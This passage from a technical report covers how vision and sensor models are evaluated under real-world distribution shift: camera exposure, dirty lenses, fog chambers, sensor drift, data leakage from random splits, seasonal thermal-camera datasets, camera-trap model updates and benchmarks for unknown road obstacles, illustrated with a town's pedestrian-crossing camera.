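| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Camera settings alone could greatly change a classifier's accuracy. With the lamps on, ResNet-50's accuracy was about 79% under its best settings and 4.5% under its worst. At one fixed manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points. Under automatic exposure, the lamps changed accuracy by at most 4.4 points, but accuracy was low with them on or off.

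ImageNet-ES also provides a direct check on whether accuracy gains on digitally altered images carry over to a real camera. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs, with and without the heavy digital alterations of DeepAugment and AugMix. The alterations raised its accuracy on the digitally altered images of ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the real camera images of ImageNet-ES went from 49.6% to 49.1%.

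When Baek and colleagues replaced half of the training pictures with images from the studio, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8%. Some of this gain may be specific to that screen and camera, since the training and test images came from the same room. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix does much better in the table, but Baek and colleagues list it as having also learned from a larger image collection. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of these two methods, and it doesn't necessarily contradict their failure.

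The experiments also tested whether a system could detect when its images were too poor to use. Two older scores, based on the classifier's confidence, followed its accuracy fairly well across the 54 combinations of light and camera settings. ViM, a newer method that is better at spotting unfamiliar objects, often accepted images on which accuracy was close to zero. A supplier should therefore test degradation detection with bad exposures as well as unfamiliar objects.

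### Can better exposure rescue the model?

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions. They used prints because a print reflects light from elsewhere, as a pedestrian does, while a screen gives off its own. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 images. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 classifiers fell from 90.7% on the original images to 34.2% on the photographs.

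They then tried a method called Lens, which takes several photographs with different settings and uses the one on which the classifier is most confident. Average accuracy rose to 59.8%. Taking all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks more than three metres. A selection of 18 fast exposures takes 0.16 seconds, but it reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the printed pictures from 39.6% to 31.4%.

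In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could repair the automatic exposures afterwards. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was 87.6% accurate on ordinary pictures and 37.7% accurate on the printed ones. The best of seven methods that adapt a model to each image raised the latter figure to 41.7%, and adding digital changes of brightness and colour did not improve on that. Combining several real exposures gave 67.3%. The digital changes were random, so a program that deliberately corrected the exposure might have recovered more accuracy.

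The poor results under automatic exposure may come from the studio. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different camera and 20 of the printed pictures, using two print sizes and two zoom settings.

| Set-up, same 20 pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
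| Published ImageNet-ES Diverse images | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Lens's 20-point advantage disappeared in all four set-ups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for a large white page and left the small picture on it too dark. They could not confirm this without the uncropped photographs, and differences in printing, lighting or camera software could also have contributed. The crossing camera could similarly set its exposure for a bright sky and leave the people below too dark, so the town should check which part of the view controls the exposure.

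The gap between the models also depended on print size. With small prints in a wide view and automatic exposure, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the plain version. That 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 pictures. With large, zoomed prints, the scores were 71.7% and 71.3%. The augmentation seems to have helped mainly with the fine detail lost in small prints, so its value to a town would depend on how large pedestrians appear in the image.

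Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars. Automatic exposure gave 62.5% accuracy and Lens 51.4%. Picking the best exposure for each model and scene, with the answers already known, gave 97.9%. This figure exaggerates the possible gain from better exposure control, because the classifier had 288 chances to be right, and even a random setting gave the right category 41% of the time. Four objects are too few to settle which method is better, but the results give no sign that the large advantage of Lens carries over to solid objects.

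### Dirty lenses

Researchers studying dirt on camera lenses have mostly built datasets for detecting it in images. *WoodScape* (2019) contains more than 10,000 labelled images from four wide-angle cameras around a car. It introduced soiling detection as a task and provided the first public data for it. A car that recognises a dirty patch can clean the lens or stop relying on that part of the view.

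Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that these data had imprecise outlines of the dirt and suffered from data leakage, meaning that training gave the model information about the test images. In video, this can happen when neighbouring frames end up in both the training and test sets. A model can then recognise a particular splash of mud instead of learning what mud looks like. A much smaller, corrected selection gave comparable results after far less training. They also found that labelling each pixel worked better than labelling whole tiles of the image.

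A good score on this task does not show how many people the detector misses through the mud. To measure that, a tester can mount a clean and a dirty camera side by side, film the same pedestrians with both and compare the miss rates. Swapping the two cameras halfway through would separate the effect of the dirt from differences between the devices.

### Fog and rain indoors

A weather chamber is a closed hall in which nozzles produce fog or rain. A tester can hold the density steady and repeat the same scene, which is nearly impossible outdoors. Unlike fog added to an image, real droplets also scatter headlamp light and return false echoes to a lidar.

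The main restriction is the length of the hall. Suppose the town wants to know whether its system can detect a lorry 60 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. Fog of that density has an attenuation of about 0.03 per metre, so 17% of the light from the lorry reaches the camera. In a hall 30 metres long, the tester could double the density of the fog and halve the distance to the lorry. The same 17% of the light would arrive, but the lorry would appear twice as large in the camera image, and a lidar would receive about four times as strong a return. Both sensors would seem to work better than they do on the road. A half-size model of the lorry would correct its size in the image but not the strength of the lidar return.

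Artificial rain also requires a tall hall, because large drops have to fall several metres before they reach their natural speed. In a low hall they fall more slowly and leave shorter streaks in the image. Testers should therefore measure the drops' size and speed as well as the amount of water.

### Gas sensors that aged for years

Long records of real ageing under controlled conditions are rare. One of the best known is the 36-month collection that Landers used, for which researchers exposed gas sensors to known substances. Such sensors drift as their surface reorganises and as earlier gases and other contamination stick to it, so the collection contains real rather than simulated drift.

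A related dataset shows how easily such a test can go wrong. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examined 18,000 recordings made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The task was to recognise ten gases with an array of 72 sensors. The team that collected the data had measured the gases in separate blocks, sometimes weeks apart, while the sensors drifted, so each gas was recorded with the sensors in a particular state.

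Dennler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas was released. It identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time. Even after they subtracted each sensor's starting value, accuracy was well above chance five seconds into the recording, still before the gas was released. They then chose three gases measured close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and subtracted the starting values. Accuracy after the gas arrived was just over 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. At least 17 publications had used the full collection to test gas recognition, and their results are probably too high.

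This criticism applies to the wind-tunnel recordings, not the 36-month collection, but anyone who uses that collection should also check the order of its measurements. The same error can occur with cameras. Jöchl and Uhl found that a method said to date photographs by their defective pixels relied on something else, most likely what the pictures showed. If the older pictures come from a ski trip and the newer ones from a summer hike, a network can use the snow to tell them apart.

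A tester who films with a clean lens all morning and a dirty one all afternoon cannot separate the effect of the dirt from that of the light. Switching between the two lenses every ten minutes, in random order, would largely solve this. For slow ageing, which cannot be reversed, Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Similarly, the crossing camera could photograph a printed test chart every week under the same lamp. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) introduces 11 collections of insect flight recordings from an optical sensor, with changes at known times, so that a tester can check whether a drift alarm goes off when it should.

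### Faults in combination, cleaning and repair

Most of these experiments change one or two things at a time. This can mislead, because haze and low sun, for example, may each be tolerable alone but not together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five faults at three levels each make 243 combinations. A supplier can start with the pairs that should make each other worse for physical reasons, such as haze with low sun or hot pixels with long exposures at night.

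How much a fault matters also depends on how often the lens is cleaned. Suppose the miss rate is 2% with a clean lens and rises by one percentage point for every month without cleaning. The average miss rate is then 3.5% if the town cleans the lens every three months and 8% if it does so once a year. A single test with artificial dirt measures the miss rate at only one level of dirt, so the town needs to know how fast dirt builds up on the real lens. Maintenance can introduce new faults, because a cloth that removes grit may scratch the lens, and a technician who replaces a broken mounting may point the camera slightly differently.

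Faults also tend to occur in particular scenes. Like artificial fog, artificial dirt therefore gives the wrong overall miss rate if the test scenes differ from those where the real fault occurs, even if it copies the fault perfectly. For example, road salt dirties the lens in winter, when it gets dark early, so a tester who applies the dirt in June should include plenty of night recordings.

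## Recordings of the same places over months and years

A camera that films one street for a year records road salt, darkness, winter coats and changing traffic in the combinations that really occur, which no studio or weather chamber can arrange. Researchers use such recordings for time-ordered tests, training a model on earlier recordings and testing it only on later ones. Because the place or the task stays the same, a fall in the score must come from something that changed over time.

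Testers who use these recordings give up control over the conditions. They cannot record the same January morning again with a clean lens to isolate the effect of dirt, so the recordings are better evidence of how much performance changes than of why.

The time between the training and test recordings should match the planned use. If the supplier of the crossing camera retrains the detector every month, it should test each version on recordings from the following month. If the detector will stay unchanged for five years, a one-month gap is much too short.

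### Why a random split leaks

Many teams instead use a random split, which divides one body of recordings at random into training and test sets. With video, this causes data leakage because nearly identical frames end up in both sets, so a good score may reflect memory of the training frames. Suppose a tester takes one frame per second from a two-minute clip and randomly puts 80% of the 120 frames in the training set. For a test frame in the middle of the clip, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the two neighboring frames is in the training set.

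Assigning each clip entirely to either the training set or the test set keeps near-copies of training frames out of the test set, but two clips from the same afternoon still share the weather and the parked cars. Splitting by day removes that overlap too. Even then, a model tested on one day in January may have trained on the days around it, which is impossible for a detector in its first January of service. A time-ordered test avoids this by withholding the whole season from training.

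Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much randomly splitting data into training and test sets can overstate a model's performance. They used a smartphone's magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields. Ore in the walls of a mine distorts the earth's magnetic field slightly differently at each spot, so a neural network can learn to recognise a stretch of tunnel from several seconds of readings.

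The network reads the signal in overlapping windows. If each window contains L readings and starts s readings after the one before it, neighbouring windows share

(L − s) / L

of their readings. With windows of 700 readings and a step of 1, the overlap is 99.86%. A random split therefore puts a near-copy of almost every test window into the training set.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 versions of the model and scored each in three ways. Each score is precision (the share of reports that are correct), averaged over all locations.

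| Test data | Median score | Typical excess of the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.99 | |
| A phone absent from training | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The excess is the median of the differences calculated for each version of the model, so it does not equal the difference between the medians. All three tests used recordings from one campaign, so the 0.41 does not include the effect of ageing. It is not all due to leakage either, because a new person carrying a new phone is a harder case even without near-copies. Increasing the step from 2 readings to 100 lowered the random-split score by 0.26, but it also left the model with fewer training windows.

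Random-split scores were also a poor basis for choosing a version. Sixteen of the versions Platte and colleagues tested received only the strength of the field and learned almost nothing. Among the other 96, random-split scores had a rank correlation of −0.05 with scores for a new phone and −0.11 with scores for a new person. The new-phone and new-person scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82).

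For example, giving the model the phone's orientation typically raised the random-split score by 0.17, but lowered it by 0.09 with a new phone and 0.05 with a new person. The way a person holds a phone is probably a useful clue only while the same people walk the same routes. A crossing detector could learn similar clues, such as a van parked beside the kerb throughout May.

### A thermal camera on a harbour front

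The thermal recordings in *Seasons in Drift* come from a camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. It filmed from May to September 2020 and from January to the spring of 2021. The researchers kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, 298 hours in total, and added weather records. A thermal camera detects heat instead of visible light, so people can look brighter than the ground in one season and darker in another.

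To see how much the length of the training period matters, the team trained two common detectors on images from the coldest day in February, the week that began with that day, or the whole month. Each training set and each monthly test set had 100 images. The table shows the detectors' average precision in finding people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Training images from | January | April | August |
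|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | One day | 80.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| | One week | 79.4 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| | One month | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | One day | 67.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| | One week | 67.4 | 27.9 | 30.6 |
| | One month | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |

Both detectors lost between a third and three-fifths of their January score by April. *Seasons in Drift* concludes that training on the more varied images from a week or a month made all the models better and more stable, but the detectors did slightly better when trained on images from a single day. With so few test images, the differences between the training periods may be chance. The conclusion better fits the autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In August, the simpler autoencoder's error was 0.024 when trained on a day's images and 0.015 when trained on a month's.

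The August images are from 2020 and the February training images are from 2021, so the design is not strictly time-ordered. The order matters little for changes that recur every year. For lasting changes, such as wear on the camera, only the April test uses images recorded after the training images.

### What explained the loss?

*Seasons in Drift* names temperature and humidity as the strongest influences, followed by whether it is day or night and how much activity is in the scene. The evidence is thin for the detectors. In a linear model, temperature accounts for a share r² of the variation in a detector's score on each image, where r is the correlation between temperature and that score.

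| Share of variation accounted for | Temperature | Humidity | Day or night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 7% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13% | 21% | 2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 46% | 40% | 30% |

The shares overlap, so they cannot be added up. Weather and daylight were much more strongly related to how the picture looked, which the autoencoder's error measures, than to whether a detector found the people in it. An alarm triggered by changes in the pictures could therefore go off while the detector is still working well.

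The team also ran Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one quantity help predict another. Whether it was day or night helped predict the Faster R-CNN detector's performance in all three versions of the test, but YOLOv5's in none.

The choice of months makes the loss harder to explain. The test images came from one cold month, one mild month and one warm month, so the effect of temperature can hardly be separated from that of everything else that differed between the months. The average temperature rose by 5 degrees from January to April and by another 12 from April to August, yet nearly all of the loss had occurred by April. April was also by far the wettest month in the recordings. Temperature probably affects a thermal camera, but it can't fully explain the loss.

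The researchers then tried to repair the detectors by adding 100 images from the week beginning 5 March to the training set. They had used the autoencoder's errors and the weather records to identify this as the first week in which the images differed clearly from February. YOLOv5's score rose from 48.6 to 66.4 in April, from 48.3 to 61.1 in August, and from 79.3 to 86.9 in January. The new training set was twice as large, so some of the gain may have come from simply having more images. A comparison with 200 images from February would have separated the effect of the larger set from the effect of the March images.

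### The same harbour, month by month

*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition held in 2022. The organisers labelled people, bicycles, motorcycles and other vehicles in 1,689 clips from 188 days. Teams again trained detectors on a day, a week or a month in February, but this time the organisers tested the detectors on each of the eight other months with recordings. The scores below are for detectors trained on the whole of February. They are lower than those in *Seasons in Drift* partly because a detector also had to draw its boxes more precisely.

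| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 30.7 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Winning team | 41.4 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 47.8 |

From January to July, the baseline's score fell by 53% and the winner's by 38%. Better engineering reduced the seasonal loss but did not remove it. The winning team combined several detectors and used neighbouring frames to confirm weak detections.

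The winner's best month was September, not one of the months closest to February. The score's class weighting may have contributed to such jumps. Motorcycles make up only 0.5% of the labelled objects but count for a quarter of the score, so a few of them can shift a month's result.

Testing every month, rather than only in January, also changed the ranking. Of the five leading teams with a month of training data, the one that came second in January finished fourth overall.

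More data from the same season helped less and less. The winner's overall score rose from 28.0 with a day of training data to 32.4 with a week and 33.8 with a month. The runner-up used only the week's images even when the whole month's were available, because it had found that more data did not improve its result. Johansen and colleagues conclude that variety matters much more than quantity. A fourth week of February images adds little to the first three, and none of them show summer conditions such as a warm July evening.

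The overall score gives more weight to months further from February, when the organisers expected more drift. This weighting suits a competition about drift, but it is not suitable for estimating a town's overall miss rate.

*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version, with more than a million frames and almost seven million labels. The added material probably does not include a second winter, since Aalborg University gives matching figures for the 2022 collection (1,069,247 frames and 6,868,067 labelled boxes). Fourteen teams submitted final results to a new competition on these data. The organisers scored both overall accuracy and consistency over time, according to the RWS workshop's *Challenge* (2025) page. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the newer detectors failed in ways that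 depended on the month.

### Wildlife cameras and updates that do harm

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 sites, a much larger sample than one harbour. The sites have camera traps, which are fixed wildlife cameras like those in the tests of Miller and colleagues. Earlier studies mostly tested whether a model trained at some sites works at others, whereas this one follows each site over time.

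The researchers took the recordings from 17 public collections and kept cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. They divided each camera's images into 30-day periods and merged periods that had too few images. At each step, a model could learn from all labelled images up to that point, and the researchers then tested it on the next period.

The researchers started with BioCLIP 2, a foundation model, or large general model that others can adapt to their own tasks. It can identify more than 800,000 species, and the researchers gave it a list of those to expect at each site. Without adaptation, its accuracy was above 90% at 161 sites but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. A good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that such a model will work well at a particular site.

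Retraining the model on images from each site made the problem much worse across 20 sites chosen to cover the range of initial accuracy.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Sites where it beat the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 75.8% | |
| Retrained on all past images | 53.2% | 0 of 20 |
| Retrained with two safeguards | 82.2% | 15 of 20 |
| With safeguards, trained on all periods | 90.4% | 20 of 20 |

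Part of the difficulty is that the two most common species at an average site account for about 71% of the images. One of the two safeguards corrects the training for the number of images of each species. The other adjusts only a small set of added weights, which preserves more of what the model had already learned. In a separate test on 20 sites, using either safeguard alone gained less than a percentage point, but using both helped a lot.

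The accuracy figures weight every species equally, so the fall to 53.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the retrained model mislabelled more animals overall. Suppose 90% of visitors are deer and 10% are foxes, and the unadapted model recognises 76% of each. If the retrained model recognises 98% of deer but only 8% of foxes, the average over species falls from 76% to 53%, while the share of all animals identified correctly rises from 76% to 89%. An ecologist looking for foxes would still reject the update, and a town should reject an updated detector that finds more adults but misses wheelchair users.

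Jeon and colleagues also measured how quickly the mix changes. If p_j(c) is the share of species c in period j, the change from one period to the next is

Σ_c | p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c) |

which is 0 if the mix stays the same and 2 if the two periods have no species in common. They average this over all successive periods. One of their example sites scored 0.12 and another 0.77. At the crossing, a fall in cyclists from 30% of road users in October to 10% in November, with pedestrians making up the rest, would score 0.4.

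Models also failed for reasons other than change over time. The researchers trained some models on images from every period at a site, including the test periods, but excluded the test images themselves. These models still did worse than the unadapted model at 214 of the 546 sites without the safeguards, and at 72 with them.

The remaining gap between 82.2% and 90.4% is therefore a rough measure of how much performance a model loses when it can't train on images from later periods. Part of the gap probably arises because a model trained on all periods also has more images to learn from. Leakage would widen the gap further if photographs of the same animal's visit ended up in both the training and test sets.

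An adapted model can also go out of date. At eight sites with more than a year of images, the researchers stopped the updates at different points and tested the frozen model on the periods that followed. Accuracy was 76.2% with no adaptation, 73.1% after updates over the first quarter of the record, and 82.7% after updates over the first three-quarters. The comparison is rough because the test periods differ, but it suggests that adapting a model to a few months of local data can be worse than not adapting it, perhaps because those months cover only one season.

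Sometimes an older version of the model did better in the next period than the newest one, as one would expect when seasons return. But Jeon and colleagues could pick the best version only by using the correct answers for that period. Simple methods for predicting whether an update would help did about as well as guessing. Until someone finds a better method, a supplier cannot assume that a detector retrained on the town's latest footage will do better next month. It has to compare the old and new versions on footage recorded after both were trained.

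### Returning to a mine after 34 months

Few teams return to a site years later to test an unchanged model. Platte and colleagues did this in an old silver mine in Germany. In the original campaign, two people walked the galleries with three phones, passing numbered markers about 25 metres apart. The model learned to identify the nearest marker and, in most cases, the walking direction, for a total of 95 classes. Thirty-four months later, one of the two people walked part of the route twice with a phone released after the first campaign. The models in the main comparison were not trained on any of that person's recordings.

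The median score of the best type of model fell from 65.6% to 18.7%. Platte and colleagues broke this loss down into components rather than concluding that the magnetic patterns in the mine had changed beyond recognition.

| How they scored the model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Original campaign, all 95 classes | 65.6% |
| 34 months later, all 95 classes | 18.7% |
| 34 months later, only the 42 classes still present | 42.2% |
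| The same, also accepting the neighbouring stretch of gallery | 63.6% |

Half of the loss came from the scoring. The team could reach only part of the mine on its return, so 53 of the 95 classes were absent from the new recordings, and each absent class scored zero. Even a perfect model would have scored only 42/95, or 44%. Leaving out the absent classes raises the score by 23.5 points.

The boundaries between places had also become less certain, because the markers had been removed after the first campaign and the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. A model could name the right place by the old boundaries and still be marked wrong. Accepting the neighbouring stretch as correct recovers another 21.4 points and leaves a gap of about 2.

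Changes in the magnetic signal may have lowered the score by more than 2 points, because the lenient score also rewards lucky guesses and the original 65.6% came from the strict score. Platte and colleagues therefore claim only that real changes in the signal lowered the score by at most 23 points. That upper limit includes any effect of the new phone and of natural variation in the earth's magnetic field.

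The model still scored far above chance, which is about 2%. In two sets of repeated training runs, about half of its answers were within one stretch of the true location, but the wrong answers were typically four stretches away, or roughly 100 metres. Whether that is good enough depends on the use, but a rescuer could not rely on a single reading.

Testing on an unseen phone or person gave a more realistic score, but did not make the models' performance last longer. Among matched versions, those developed with a random split scored 0.333 after 34 months, and those developed with the stricter splits scored 0.342 and 0.343. Platte and colleagues do not conclude that the stricter splits had a real advantage, since a difference in training settings could have produced a gap of this size.

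### Reports of things that are no longer there

Leaving out the absent classes hides some errors. If the model reports a place that nobody visited, the mistake doesn't lower the precision of any of the 42 remaining classes, because each class's precision is calculated only from reports of that class. A model could therefore wrongly place many people in closed galleries and still score well.

Platte and colleagues therefore also calculate the out-of-present-scope rate, which is the share of all of a model's answers that name a class no longer present.

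| | Precision on the 42 remaining classes | Out-of-present-scope rate | All answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 35.5% | 41% | 22.7% |
| Type B | 34.0% | 12% | 31.2% |

Type A looks slightly better in the first column, but four in ten of its answers named places no longer in the test. Random guessing would give a rate of 53/95, or 56%.

The same can happen at a crossing if a town closes its tram line and the detector starts to label some long lorries as trams. These errors do not lower the precision for lorries or pedestrians. The town could detect the problem at once by counting reported trams, and it would not need to label any footage because it knows there are no trams.

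### Other long recordings

Several collections cover more tasks or places. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, combines ten datasets with shifts between sites, devices or periods. Miller and colleagues took their satellite, wildlife and tissue images from WILDS. Platte and colleagues cite it as evidence that ordinary test scores systematically overstate performance under such shifts. Wild-Time, a later benchmark, covers only change over time.

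Researchers who record from vehicles often repeat a route. The Oxford RobotCar and Boreas recordings each cover about a year of drives, so the same buildings appear in different weather and seasons. Such recordings suit tests of systems that have to recognise where they are. They are less useful for estimating how many pedestrians a fixed camera misses, because a car that passes a crossing once a week and has it in view for 15 seconds records about a minute there each month.

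Other researchers keep the task the same but vary the site. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of succulent plants taken in 38 Chinese cities over 47 consecutive months. Many of the plants change colour with the seasons and then change back, while growth permanently changes their shape. A tester can see the same season several times in these images, but differences between cities and photographers are mixed in with differences between years.

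### Changes that arrive together

At a single site, season, traffic, hardware and labelling often change at the same time. The harbour recordings run from May 2020 to April 2021, during the pandemic, so the number of people in them may reflect restrictions as well as the weather. The later mine recordings used a different phone and different markers, and were made nearly three years after the original campaign.

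*Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data* (Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2021) points out that seasonal variation also hides lasting drift. The paper deals with data such as firewall logs, but the same problem arises with cameras. Suppose the crossing camera misses 2% of pedestrians in its first June and 6% in January. The extra 4 points could come from winter or from half a year of haze on the lens. If the miss rate is 3% the following June, a lasting change has raised it by about 1 point in summer light. The town still cannot attribute the other 3 points to winter alone, because haze does more harm in low sun than in high sun.

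Running the old and new cameras side by side is especially useful if a technician replaces the camera in October, because the change of hardware then coincides with the start of winter. Labels can also drift. New annotators may draw a box around a person half hidden by a bus where earlier annotators did not, which raises the detector's miss rate even though nothing on the street has changed. To check for this, the town can mix some old frames with the new ones and have the same annotators label both without knowing the dates.

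Recordings from a single winter cannot show how much the miss rate varies between winters, however many pedestrians are labelled. Suppose the town labels 10,000 pedestrians in its first winter and finds a miss rate of 6%. Treating each pedestrian as independent, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points. But if the true rate varies from winter to winter with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between this winter and the next will typically be about 2.8 points. Labelling ten times as many pedestrians from the same winter would shrink the standard error but leave the difference between winters unchanged. Adding other crossings in the same region would help only partly, because they all had the same snow.

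## Tests with objects the system was never taught

Recordings of past winters do not include types of road user that appeared later. Altering the images does not add new types either, because each altered image keeps its original label. To test the crossing camera on delivery robots, a tester has to use a real robot or a picture of one and decide what the detector should report.

When the first robot enters the crossing, the detector may miss it, label it as a known object, or flag it as unknown. A tester should count these outcomes separately because the signal reacts differently to each. Suppose the signal holds traffic for pedestrians and unknown objects but not for vehicles, and a robot crosses 100 times in front of two detectors.

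| | Missed | "Vehicle" | "Pedestrian" | Flagged as unknown | Signal holds traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 times |
| Detector B | 30 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 times |

Detector A misses fewer robots than detector B, and both flag the same number as unknown. But the signal protects the robot more than twice as often with detector B, because B labels more robots as pedestrians, which is the safer mistake at this crossing.

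### How to score an unknown flag

Most benchmarks for unfamiliar objects score only how well the system flags them. The system gives every object or pixel a score for how unfamiliar it looks and flags everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two, as average precision does for a detector, and a perfect system scores 100%. The other common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar objects the system flags when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

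A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. If π is the share of road users that are of an unknown kind, r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

Suppose one road user in 10,000 is of an unknown kind, and the system flags 95% of those and 1% of all others. Among 100,000 road users, it flags 9 or 10 of the 10 unknown ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In a test set with equal numbers of unknown and familiar objects, about 99% of the same system's flags would be right. For half the flags to be right on the street, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

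Whether 1,000 false flags matter depends on what each one triggers. A few extra seconds of red light may be acceptable, but calling out a technician each time would not be. The area under the curve also depends on how rare unknown objects are, so a town cannot fairly compare scores from test sets with different shares of them. The false-alarm rate does not depend on that share.

### Withheld classes and pasted objects

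The easiest test to set up withholds a class that already has labels. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) removed the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of the object classes in COCO's training images to create unknown classes. This gives a tester thousands of labelled images at once. But the withheld objects remain in the training images as background, whereas a vehicle invented after the training footage was recorded does not appear in it at all. If the network was pretrained on web images, those images probably also included the withheld class.

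Another kind of test uses ordinary street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Fishyscapes Static, a set of about 1,000 images, takes its street scenes from Cityscapes. Its companion set uses photographs of real objects on the road. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods on validation images from both sets. The table gives the area under the curve before an optional clean-up step.

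| Method | Pasted objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| SAFe | 97.5% | 60.4% |
| PixOOD | 96.6% | 40.6% |

The methods score within 1.4 points of each other on pasted objects but are 41 points apart on real ones, so a buyer who saw only the pasted-object results would miss how much the choice of method can matter. Pasting may leave traces, such as unnatural edges or lighting, that make an object easy to find. The real objects also fill a much smaller part of the image, which may contribute to the gap.

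*LARAD* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own method, which scored 98.0% on pasted objects and 77.8% on real ones. It lists PixOOD at 93.6% on the real objects, far above the 40.6% in the table. The two papers may have used different images or settings, so a town should compare methods only within one paper or on one public leaderboard.

### Real obstacles on real roads

For the *Lost and Found* dataset (2016), researchers placed 37 types of obstacle, such as lost cargo, on roads and recorded 112 video sequences in 13 street settings. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), 26 of the 37 types appear in both parts of the dataset, so if a detector is trained on one part and tested on the other, most of the "unknown" object types were in its training data. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) also found that the dataset contains labelling mistakes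 and counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although ordinary training data contain both.

Chan and colleagues' own benchmark has two sets of real images. One has 100 web pictures with 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 pictures with 31 types of obstacle on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. The team keeps the labels secret, so researchers submit their results for scoring. Scores have risen a lot since 2021.

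| | Anomalies: area under curve | Anomalies: false alarms at 95% detection | Obstacles: area under curve | Obstacles: false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple confidence score, 2021 | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Best method, 2021 | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| LARAD, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% | | |
| SAFe, 2026 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels in the obstacle set and ordinary road covers 39%, so even a method with a low false alarm rate can flag more road pixels than obstacle pixels. At 95% detection, the best method of 2021 had a false alarm rate of 0.8%, and by the formula above, only 27% of the pixels it flagged belonged to an obstacle. SAFe cut the rate to 0.04%, which raises that share to 88%.

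These scores count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Suppose a test contains a cow that covers 100,000 pixels and ten small obstacles of 500 pixels each. A system that finds only the cow detects 95% of the unknown pixels and one of the 11 objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also calculate an F1 score from the objects found, the objects missed and the false alarms,

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

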